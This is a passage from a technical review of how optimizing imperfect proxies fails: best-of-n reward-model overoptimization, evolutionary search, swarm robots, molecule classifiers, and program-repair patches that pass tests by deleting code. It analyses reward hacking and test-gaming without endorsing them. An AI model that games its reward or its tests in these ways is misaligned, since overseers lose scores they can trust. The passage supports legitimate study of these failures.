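Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected candidates goes back to the average of all candidates. A very high proxy score is then nearly always due to a very large error, so it carries almost no information about V. A companion theorem covers light tails, where X is again independent of V and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. In that case, if V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without bound.

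In every column of the next table, V is standard normal among ordinary candidates. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The middle columns keep the normal error but add one exploit with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 0. Each evaluation has a 0.001 chance of finding it.

| n | Normal error: true value | Severity | Normal error plus one exploit: true value | Severity | Heavy-tailed error: true value | Severity |
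|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.08 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.03 | 177 |

A single rare exploit causes much the same loss of true value as a heavy tail, even though the exploit's error has a fixed size. The theorem for heavy tails doesn't cover this case, because ordinary candidates would eventually outscore the exploit. But that would take about a trillion evaluations, so the limit is irrelevant for any realistic budget. At n = 100, the cases with and without the exploit are hard to tell apart.

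This makes dangerous tails hard to detect by sampling. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a language model with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked approximately normal, and they concluded that the reward model was probably light-tailed. But a sample of that size has an 85 percent chance of missing an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 responses.

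A high correlation between the proxy and the true objective does not guarantee that strong selection is safe either. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive rough limits on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 and an error that follows a power law (a particularly heavy tail), they warn against keeping fewer than the top 14 percent, or about the best of seven. Under their formula for normal errors, the same correlation would allow keeping one candidate in 50 billion. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the true value has an upper limit and the error is exponential. There, the true value rises to a plateau, after which further search neither raises nor lowers it.

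All these results require V and X to be independent. Exploits tend to break that condition because a candidate that exploits a flaw can score well without doing the task. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze an example in which large heavy-tailed errors occur with low true values. As the proxy score rises, the average true value falls to its minimum, well below the average for randomly chosen candidates. Without independence, even light-tailed errors don't guarantee a gain in true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, only candidates with middling true values have any error, and that error is normally distributed. Strong selection then favors those candidates, and the gain disappears.

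### Measured curves for best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues measured how the true value changes as n grows, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true objective because human judgments would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, used these as proxies to choose the best of n responses, and recorded the gold model's scores for the chosen responses.

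They expressed the strength of selection as a distance d between the original distribution of responses and the distribution of winners:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The gold score, measured from its starting level, then followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β and so declined later. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the second experiment was a real prediction. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples increases d only from 2.4 to 3.2, which is why a study of best-of-n sampling has to multiply its budget many times over to see the curve bend.

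Independent normal error cannot be the whole explanation for the decline, because it would allow only a rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy becoming unreliable on responses unlike any in its training data. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the reward models they tested, suspect that error and true value depend on each other. Exploits would be consistent with either explanation, but we cannot tell from the gold score alone whether a bad winner used an identifiable flaw or the proxy just misjudged it.

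Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a way to predict the peak when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose that the proxy scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

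n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)]

The turning point is extremely sensitive to the spread of the scores. With a difference in means of 1 and σ_c = 1, it is about 260 samples if σ_w is 1.3 but about 270,000 if σ_w is 1.2. Two scorers that look almost the same in a small test could therefore have very different safe budgets.

Yano and colleagues checked the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a pattern that leads to a rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and fall on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible shapes: the true reward may improve throughout, worsen from the start, or worsen first and improve later.

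In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested Gao and colleagues' setup with newer models to see how the peak depends on the quality of the scorer. They trained proxies on M comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), which explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the data do not settle the exact form.

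Aouad and colleagues also derive how much selection a scorer can support. In their model, the useful value of d² grows as the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Because d² is close to log n, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to M. Drawing ten times as many samples without extra harm would then take a scorer trained on about ten times as many comparisons. Their fits concern the height of the peak, so they support this limit more directly than they support Gao and colleagues' formula for the decline.

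### Where evolution departs from independent draws

Evolution makes new candidates by altering successful old ones, so the chance of finding an exploit changes during a run. Suppose an exploit needs two particular changes, and a new candidate has a 0.001 chance of acquiring each. Independent sampling has to produce both in the same candidate, which takes a million evaluations on average. If the first change alone raises the proxy score, selection keeps it and later candidates inherit it. The search then needs about 1,000 evaluations for each change, or 2,000 in all. If the first change lowers the score, selection removes it, and evolution loses most of its advantage over independent sampling. The time to find an exploit can therefore depend more on how its partial versions score than on how complicated it is.

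With such stepping stones, the chance of discovery at first grows faster than the budget. If the exploit takes two changes that each raise the score, the chance of having found it is about 0.005 percent after 10 evaluations, 0.5 percent after 100 and 26 percent after 1,000. Early on, ten times the budget makes discovery a hundred times as likely, and with three changes it would be a thousand times. With independent draws that have fixed chances of success, ten times the budget makes discovery at most ten times as likely, even when researchers pool scorers with different values of f. A curve that rises faster than in proportion to the budget is therefore evidence against independent draws.

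Inheritance also produces copies. Researchers measure how strongly an algorithm selects by switching off variation and counting the generations until copies of the single best candidate fill the population. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) gives this count as the standard definition of takeover time. In tournament selection with pairs, the algorithm repeatedly picks two candidates at random and copies the better one, so the number of copies of a rare top candidate roughly doubles each generation. On average, these copies fill a population of 100 in about 9 generations, 1,000 in 13 and 10,000 in 17.

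Other selection methods can be far slower. Under roulette-wheel selection, where a candidate's chance of being copied is proportional to its score, takeover time typically grows as N log N, according to *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), compared with log N for tournaments. Going from a population of 100 to one of 10,000 multiplies N log N by 200 but only doubles log N. A new exploit can also be lost by chance. In tournaments of two, it has a 14 percent probability of never being drawn in its first generation, in which case it dies out unless the algorithm always keeps its best candidate.

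Discovery and takeover both take time, and population size affects them in opposite directions. *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) also separates takeover time from "upgrade time", the wait for a better candidate. The table below applies this distinction to an exploit that needs a long series of changes, each of which raises the score and has a 0.001 chance of occurring in each new candidate. Every row uses 100,000 evaluations.

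| Population N | Generations G | Generations until the next step appears | Generations for takeover | Steps completed if copies spread at once | Steps completed if every step needs full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 9 | 95 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 13 | 63 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 17 | 10 | 1 |

A real search should fall between the last two columns, because some carriers of one step will acquire the next before takeover is complete. In both columns, the small population gets much further with the same number of evaluations. If a single lucky draw can produce the exploit, and the chance of that draw stays the same throughout the run, all three rows would do equally well, because only N × G matters.

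Takeover also distorts the Good-Turing estimate. If a run discovers one exploit and makes 500 copies of it, the exploit no longer counts as seen once, and the estimated chance of finding something new drops to zero. Counting runs instead of candidates fixes this. If 40 independent runs find three exploits that each occur in only one run, the next run should yield about 3/40, or 0.075, new exploits on average. Böhme notes a related bias in software testing, where tools that steer towards promising inputs change the chances as they run, though the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down.

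New discoveries may stop once copies fill the population. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) describes how, if an algorithm selects only the very best individuals, the population after a few generations consists of slightly different copies of a few of them. The search then explores only the neighborhood of those candidates. A run dominated by an exploit may never find the honest solution that would have scored higher, and a run dominated by an honest solution may never find an exploit that a fresh start would have reached easily.

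The discovery curve can therefore level off well below 100 percent even when every run could have found the exploit. Suppose runs converge after 1,000 evaluations, and 20 percent have found the exploit by then. Extending one run to 10,000 evaluations leaves its chance of success at 20 percent, whereas with ten fresh runs of 1,000 evaluations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. But if the search keeps its diversity and the exploit needs 5,000 evaluations of steady build-up, the ten short runs would find nothing and the long run might succeed.

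Searches with language models suggest that inheritance matters more on some tasks than on others. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a model wrote control programs for mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving the best score, while independent prompting gained little after the first draws. However, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. For many published systems, the benefit of inheritance is unknown. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 such systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random or restarted search on the same budget.

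Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the best way to divide a budget between fresh starts and longer runs also varied with the search strategy, the task and the total budget. They tested three strategies on five tasks over a full grid of starts and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty.

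## Experiments that measured the real goal at several budgets

Researchers in swarm robotics and drug design have taken candidates from several points in a search and tested them on a measure not used for selection. In the swarm experiment, real performance fell late in the search. In drug design, one team reported that independent scores fell further behind the score guiding the search as it went on. A second team replied that much the same gap existed before any search.

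### Robots gathering on a black circle

Birattari and colleagues, in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, gave 20 e-pucks (small two-wheeled robots) the task of gathering on one of two black circles in a walled arena. The robots start each four-minute trial at random positions. The score is the number of robots on the more crowded circle at the end, divided by 20, so 14 robots on one circle and 3 on the other earn 0.7. The same formula applies in simulation and in the real arena, so the difference between the two scores directly measures severity.

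Each robot runs a neural network with 50 adjustable numbers. A search method called EvoStick evolves a population of 100 networks. In each generation, it scores every network over 10 simulated trials, keeps the best 20 unchanged and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of those 20. The team ran EvoStick 30 times for 256 generations each and saved the best network from each run at four points.

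| Generation | Evaluations so far in the run | Simulations so far in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| 256 | 25,600 | 256,000 |

They then tested each of the 120 saved networks once in a new simulation and once on the real robots. A tracking system moved the robots to random starting positions and computed the scores, to limit human influence. The real trials took eight hours of robot time in total. Replacing all 7.68 million simulations in the search with real trials would have taken 58 years, so selection has to rely on the simulator.

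The winning score of the best of 100 networks came partly from lucky trials, and the new simulation removes that advantage by scoring the network on fresh trials. Any average difference that remains between simulation and reality must come from differences between the simulator and the world, or from chance in the new trials.

Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the real robots. Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign, and had predicted it by analogy with overfitting in machine learning. A fall in the real score is stronger evidence than a widening gap between the two scores, because independent normal errors in the simulator would widen the gap without lowering real performance.

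The team used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check that the changes were not random. The test ranks the changes in the 30 runs by size, ignoring their direction, and compares the total ranks of the rises and the falls. It compares each run with itself, so differences between good and bad runs cancel out. Both changes were significant at the 95 percent level.

With only one real trial per network, the experiment can show that real performance fell on average, but not in what share of runs it fell. If a network's real score varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two single trials has a standard deviation of 0.28, so a drop of 0.2 in one run could easily be due to chance. The average difference over 30 runs has a standard error of only 0.05, so an average drop of 0.1 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

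This matters for telling overfitting from exploits. The team interprets the result as overfitting, and nobody identified a simulator flaw that the late networks exploited. But a significant result could come from either a small decline in nearly every run or a sudden collapse in a few. If six of the 30 runs collapsed and the other 24 changed at random, the p-value would typically be right at the significance threshold.

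The experiment also covers only one task and one search method, which is why Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary. Only the number of generations varied, so the results don't show what a larger population would do. The checkpoints are a factor of four apart, which leaves the best stopping point very uncertain. The team describes the test as a check on a trend visible in the plotted averages. If they would have tested whichever of the three intervals between checkpoints showed a fall, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 14 percent instead of 5.

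An earlier experiment by Birattari makes the result more plausible. He tuned a search algorithm's settings on one instance of the quadratic assignment problem, which asks how to place facilities to minimize the cost of transport between them, and tested the settings on another instance. Past a certain amount of tuning, the cost kept falling on the tuning instance but began to rise on the other.

### Follow-ups in swarm robotics

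Later studies confirm the gap between simulation and reality, but they do not repeat the finding that real performance falls as the search continues. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks on five tasks with real robots. All nine did well in simulation and much worse in reality. The team gave every method the same budget of 200,000 simulations, so they could not observe how real performance changes as the search continues. They consider early stopping promising but think it needs more research before designers can rely on it.

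Their videos also suggest a possible cause. Simulated robots slip past one another and along the walls, while real robots get stuck, probably because the simulator does not model friction accurately enough. The problem grows as robots crowd together, and the black-circle task rewards crowding. If the evolved networks depend on slipping, part of what looks like overfitting would be an exploit of this specific flaw. Correcting the friction model and retesting the saved networks would help show whether they do.

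Kuckling, Stützle and Birattari (2020), in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, compared ten design methods on four tasks at budgets of 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 simulations, with ten runs per method. They used a "pseudo-reality", a second simulation with different noise, in place of real robots. Its light sensors are far less reliable than in the first simulation, its wheels are three times as noisy, and robots lose 90 percent of the messages from their neighbors instead of 85 percent.

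EvoStick's networks lost a lot of performance in pseudo-reality on all four tasks at the smallest budget, and they had the largest losses of any method at the largest budget. Some methods that assemble ready-made behaviors also lost more than competing methods at 50,000 simulations, which Kuckling and colleagues interpret as possible overdesign. However, their statistical comparisons are mostly between methods at the same budget. Their largest budget is also smaller than the 64,000 simulations after which real performance fell in the black-circle experiment, so it may have been too small to show a decline.

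For some purposes, a second simulation is a reasonable substitute for reality. Ligot and Birattari (2020), in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, designed controllers on one simulation model and tested them on another. Performance dropped even when the second model was no more complex than the first, so a drop can occur without reality being too complicated for the simulator, which is the usual explanation. The result held when they drew many test models at random around the original. Ligot (2023) found that tests in such models, called pseudo-realities, predict real performance better than current practice does. Using them makes it practical to repeat the black-circle experiment with more tasks, more checkpoints and many more trials per network.

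Results from a different robot also fit the overfitting explanation. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues moved controllers between the e-puck and a robot about three times its size. EvoStick's controllers beat those of Chocolate, a method that combines ready-made behaviors, when both ran in simulation on the robot they were designed for, but Chocolate's did better after the move. This study also used only one budget.

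Outside swarm robotics, *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes a four-legged robot whose controller walked 1.29 meters in simulation but 0.41 meters in reality. Another version of the search occasionally tested candidates on the real robot and favored behaviors that looked similar in both settings. After 200,000 simulated evaluations and 11 real tests, it produced a controller that walked 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 in reality, so a few real tests can prevent most of the drop in performance. But tests that guide the search are no longer held out, and a study would need further real tests to measure how the gap grows with budget.

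### Molecules that please one classifier

In computer-aided drug design, researchers often search for molecules that a trained classifier predicts will act on a chosen protein. The true objective is activity in a laboratory test, which is far too slow and expensive to run on every candidate. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) therefore used additional classifiers as independent checks.

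They split the known molecules for each of three proteins into halves with the same proportion of active ones, then trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that predict a molecule is active.

- The search classifier learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
- The same-data control also learned from the first half but started from a different random seed.
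- The other-data control learned from the second half.

If a molecule scores well only with the search classifier, it may do so because of quirks in that particular forest. If it also scores well with the same-data control but not with the other-data control, the high score probably comes from chance patterns in the first half of the data.

Three search methods then optimized the search score, with ten runs of each. One was a genetic algorithm that mutated and recombined molecular graphs. Another repeatedly retrained a neural network on its own best molecules, and the third moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of chemical space. As the search score rose, both control scores fell behind it and sometimes declined. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, this gap appeared for every protein and every method, including the genetic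 algorithm.

Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the classifier. They recommended ending a search once the control scores stop rising. However, the molecules set aside for a control classifier cannot be used to train the one that guides the search.

### Disagreement before the search

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned the assumption that the three classifiers would agree about high-scoring molecules not produced by a search. The argument from the control scores depends on that agreement, but two classifiers can be equally accurate overall and still rank different molecules at the top.

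They had good reason to doubt it. The data for one protein, EGFR, included 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half contained about 20 active molecules. The forests could also give a single training molecule its own branch, which makes it easy to learn chance patterns in the sample.

Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of the molecules before training any classifier. They enlarged this held-out set about tenfold with close chemical variants. They could do this because comparing classifiers does not require knowing whether a molecule is really active. Then they scored the set with all three classifiers.

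For molecules with the highest search scores, the search score and the other-data control score already differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the EGFR data, the highest search scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the same molecules scored below 0.2 with the other-data control. A search that simply found more molecules like these would end with a large gap between the two scores, even though the same kind of gap appears in an ordinary sample.

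The gap can also widen during such a search. The following invented figures show how.

| Search score | Average control score of held-out molecules | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The gap grows sevenfold as the search moves from molecules scoring 0.2 to molecules scoring 0.6. It grows because the search reaches the range where the classifiers disagree most, not because the relationship between them has changed.

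To apply this idea to the real searches, Langevin and colleagues calculated what control scores to expect at each step:

1. Divide the range of search scores into 25 bins, and record the control scores of the held-out molecules in each bin.
2. At a given step of the search, take the search score of each generated molecule.
3. For each one, draw 10 control scores at random from the held-out molecules in the same bin.
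4. Find the interval that contains 95 percent of all these draws.

This is a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of a population. If the observed control scores lie inside it, the initial disagreement between the classifiers is enough to explain them. In the searches that Langevin and colleagues reproduced, the control scores never fell below the interval.

They reexamined a second piece of evidence, Renz and colleagues' observation that the generated molecules resembled those in the first half of the data more than those in the second half. For two of the three proteins, the top-scoring held-out molecules showed the same bias.

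### How much the reply establishes

The initial disagreement is real, and the original study needed to allow for it. However, a search could exploit the classifier quite heavily and still pass the interval test, because the test compares averages over many molecules with an interval that describes where individual molecules should fall. Suppose that control scores should spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The 95 percent interval then runs from 0.01 to 0.39, so an observed average of 0.05 would pass. But the expected average is 0.2, and with only ten independent molecules, an average of 0.05 would already be about four standard errors too low.

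The reply fits the same-data control less well than the other-data control. Among held-out molecules, the gap between the same-data control score and the search score did not grow as the search score rose. Such disagreement would produce a fairly steady gap, but Renz and colleagues saw the gap widen. Initial disagreement also can't easily explain a decline in a control score unless held-out molecules with higher search scores have lower control scores.

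There is no baseline for search scores above that of the highest-scoring held-out molecule, which is about 0.6 in the EGFR data. Above that score, the test cannot distinguish expected disagreement from exploitation.

Langevin and colleagues also ran new searches in two setups where the classifiers agreed from the start. In the first, they used molecules tested on the enzyme ALDH1 and built the two halves from closely matched pairs. In the second, they kept the original data on the protein JAK2 but used forests of 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules at the end of each branch. With the same three search methods, the control scores now stayed close to the search score.

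The new searches also started from different molecules. Renz and colleagues had used random molecules from a large public database, while Langevin and colleagues used their held-out set. Langevin and colleagues argue that a search should begin with molecules like those the classifier learned from, because otherwise the procedure itself gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs. That is sensible advice, and *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* likewise treats such inputs as a source of reward hacking. But because the classifiers and the starting molecules changed together, the new searches can't show which change closed the gap. Running searches with agreeing classifiers from the old starting molecules, and with disagreeing classifiers from the new ones, would separate the two effects.

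Agreement between classifiers doesn't prove success either, because a search that exploits a blind spot they share raises all their scores together. Matching the two halves pair by pair makes shared blind spots more likely, because it makes the other-data control more like the search classifier. Langevin and colleagues did find poor molecules in the new searches. The neural network produced repeated rings and long chains with sulfur-sulfur bonds, which a medicinal chemist would reject.

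They concede that their results do not rule out exploitation. Staying inside the interval shows only that exploitation is not needed to explain the gap, and it may still have happened. In their discussion, they nevertheless attribute the gap to initial disagreement and not to exploitation, which is more than the interval test supports.

The dispute is also partly about the cause of the shortfall. Langevin and colleagues attribute it to classifiers trained on too little data, while Renz and colleagues attribute it to how searches use such classifiers. The baseline is relevant to the cause, and therefore to the remedy, but it does not make the shortfall smaller for someone who needs an active molecule.

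### A simulated assay

Neither team knew whether the generated molecules were really active. Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, avoided this problem by simulating the true objective as well. They set up a neural network that returns a value for any molecule on each of several imaginary laboratory tests. Its output is the true score by definition, so they could look up that score for every molecule the search produced.

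The rest of the procedure imitates a drug project. The team trained predictors on a small initial sample of molecules with known true scores, then searched for new molecules that the predictors rated highly. They selected the molecules predicted to meet the target profile and checked them against their true values. They did this with one objective and with two, using either logistic regression or a random forest as the predictor.

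Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors' estimated accuracy was excellent. The team expects the problem to be worse with several objectives, because the initial sample then contains no molecule that meets all of them and the predictors have to extrapolate. They define hacking as a rise in the predicted score while the real score stagnates or falls. This criterion is better than disagreement between two classifiers because it is based on the true objective.

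The false positive rate among the final molecules still needs to be compared with the rate before the search. Suppose that 1 percent of ordinary molecules meet the target profile and that a predictor classifies 95 percent of both good and bad molecules correctly. Then 84 percent of the ordinary molecules it accepts are false positives. A search that ended with 84 percent false positives would not have raised the rate. A simulated assay makes it possible to measure the starting rate directly and track how it changes as the budget grows.

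Using an artificial network makes the experiment less realistic, because the network may be easier or harder to predict than biology and its flaws may be of a different kind. The results show that accurate-looking predictors can mislead a search, but not how often this happens in real drug projects.

### What gap to expect without exploitation

A growing gap between the proxy and an independent measure is evidence of exploitation only to the extent that it exceeds the gap expected without exploitation at the same proxy score. In the invented table above, molecules with a search score of 0.6 have an average control score of 0.25, so a gap of 0.35 exists before the search. If a search produced molecules with the same search score but an average control score of 0.10, the gap would be 0.50, and only the additional 0.15 would need another explanation. The same correction applies to held-out gaps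 in coding tasks.

In that example the control score also falls, from 0.15 for molecules at the start to 0.10 at the end. The baseline predicts a rise from 0.15 to 0.25, so the fall must have another cause. The objection is therefore weaker against the swarm result than against the original molecule result. An imperfect proxy would be expected to produce a widening gap while both scores rise, but real performance falls only if later networks do worse on the real floor than earlier ones from the same run.

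The swarm studies also have a baseline, though it comes from a different experiment. Hasselmann and colleagues tested a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns for a random length of time. Nobody optimized this behavior, and it scored about the same in simulation and reality. This supports their view that overfitting, not a poor simulator, explains most of the evolved networks' drop in score from simulation to reality. The comparison is only suggestive, because a random walk scores poorly even in simulation, so its score can't drop much. A hand-written controller that does well in simulation would be a fairer baseline, because its score could drop as much as the evolved networks' scores.

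Even a gap well above the baseline may be overfitting, and calling it an exploit requires identifying a specific flaw. One known flaw is that docking scores, which are computer estimates of how well a molecule fits a protein, favor greasy, carbon-rich molecules that stick to many proteins and dissolve badly. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), a generative model optimized the docking score alone at several budgets, and the best-scoring molecules were of this kind and useless as drug candidates. The demonstration used a single run, so it cannot show how the chance of exploiting the flaw changes with budget.

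## Counts of false fixes and software faults

Researchers in automated program repair and in fuzzing, a method of finding software faults, run many searches and record what each one finds. Their results therefore include the total number of searches, which collections of reported cases lack. Neither field set out to study exploits, but repair researchers count patches that pass the tests without fixing the program, and many of these are exploits. Fuzzing researchers count crashes, which are faults that the search does not select for.

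### What GenProg's patches did

A repair system searches for a patch, a small change that makes a faulty program pass its test suite. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran the repair system GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs and reported repairs for 55. Successful runs took 96 minutes on average, and unsuccessful runs took 11.2 hours.

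In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked all 414 reported patches. Only 110 passed when the team ran the tests properly, and only 5 were correct. Those 5 repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

The other 304 patches passed because of flaws in the scorer. The test script for the PHP programming language is itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the same copy of PHP that it was patching. If a patch made PHP crash, the test script crashed too. The scorer read only the upper part of the exit status, which is zero after either a crash or a success, so it could record a crash as a pass. Problems of this kind caused the scorer to accept 167 false PHP patches. The other 137 were for libtiff, an image library. Most of its test scripts checked only that the program reported a normal exit, whatever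 output it produced.

Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole test suite pass. Some patches removed security checks that had fired at the wrong time, which reintroduced the vulnerabilities those checks had prevented.

Such exploits don't need a large search budget. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a statement or making a function return early. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and found a correct patch for 3 of the 27. It had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each of those 27 defects.

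GenProg's evolution may have contributed little to these results. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a faulty program already passed every test but one. That leaves almost no partial progress for selection to act on, and Qi and colleagues point out that the search can easily become random. A rival system that used random search reportedly found patches in fewer attempts. GenProg's counts may therefore reflect independent draws more than selection toward an exploit.

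Qi and colleagues also repaired the scorer, added tests that exposed the false patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced one. The new runs produced 13 patches, all wrong. After the team added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches. Fixing the scorer and adding tests did not lead GenProg to correct repairs, probably because its search space contained very few.

### How common wrong patches are

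In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured how often correct and wrong patches occur in the spaces that repair systems search. They used 69 of GenProg's 105 defects because the other 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to the programs, not faults.

SPR and Prophet each list candidate patches, rank them and test them in ranked order, rather than evolving them. SPR ranks patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet uses a statistical model trained on patches by human programmers.

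Long and Rinard defined 16 search-space settings by letting the systems change 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 program statements and by switching each of two extra families of edits on or off. With 69 defects, this made 1,104 search spaces. For 45 defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, they ran both systems in all 16 settings for up to 12 hours each, for 768 runs in total.

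If a search space contains no correct patch, every patch that passes is a false fix, so searching longer can only make a false fix more likely.

Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, even where correct patches existed. In its standard search space, SPR found 2,558 passing patches for the defects outside PHP, of which 8 were correct, or about 320 wrong patches for each correct one. For the PHP defects, it found 197 passing patches, of which 15 were correct, or about 12 wrong for each correct one.

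Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the tests. PHP has 8,471 of them, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. The programs differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of testing.

In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran GenProg and a random-search tool on 956 faulty versions of six small student programs, then judged the patches on held-out tests. Both tools produced worse patches when the tests that guided the search covered less of the program. When a program started with few faults, the patched version was often worse than the original.

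### Larger spaces, fewer real fixes

The enlarged search space contained correct patches for five more defects, but both systems found fewer correct patches in it. The table compares the standard space with the largest one across the 24 defects.

| System and space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | First passing patch correct | First passing patch wrong | No passing patch in 12 hours |
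|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Long and Rinard give two reasons for the decline. A larger space contains more candidate patches to test, so a system may run out of time before it reaches the correct one. A larger space also contains more wrong patches that pass the tests, and a system that returns the first passing patch never gets to a correct one further down the list.

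Prophet had nine fewer correct results, as four more defects ended in a wrong patch and five more in no patch. SPR had four fewer correct results but also one fewer wrong patch, so its whole net loss came from running out of time. The share of first passing patches that were wrong still rose for both systems, from 32 to 65 percent for Prophet and from 48 to 56 percent for SPR.

The number of wrong patches found in 12 hours also depended on how the search space grew. When the space included more complicated conditions, SPR found 10,823 passing patches outside PHP instead of 2,558, although the number of correct ones fell from 8 to 6. When SPR could change 2,000 statements instead of 200, the number of passing patches fell to 751, presumably because it spent more time on candidates that failed.

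This experiment varied the size of the search space but kept the time limit fixed, so it does not show how false fixes increase with search budget. In the largest space, seven of Prophet's 24 searches had found nothing after 12 hours. A correct patch existed in the space for each of those seven searches, so more time could have produced real fixes, false ones or both. Counts of passing patches after one, three and six hours would have partly shown the effect of search budget.

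*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) examines the number of attempts. In a preliminary test with 200 patches per bug, most of the passing patches appeared among the first 30, so the researchers used a limit of 30 from then on. This saves money, but it also excludes the later patches, where rarer false fixes would turn up.

### Fuzzing as an evolutionary search

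A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. It changes existing inputs at random, keeps any new input that reaches new code, and then makes further changes to the inputs it kept. This is a form of evolutionary search in which selection rewards new coverage. AFL, libFuzzer and honggfuzz, three widely used fuzzers, use genetic algorithms, according to *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021).

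Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discovery grows with computing power. They collected more than four CPU-years of data on nearly 300 programs:

- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, with four runs of six hours each.
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability, with 20 runs of six hours each.
- Six other open-source programs, with ten runs each, mostly of 96 hours.

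The number of additional discoveries grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines:

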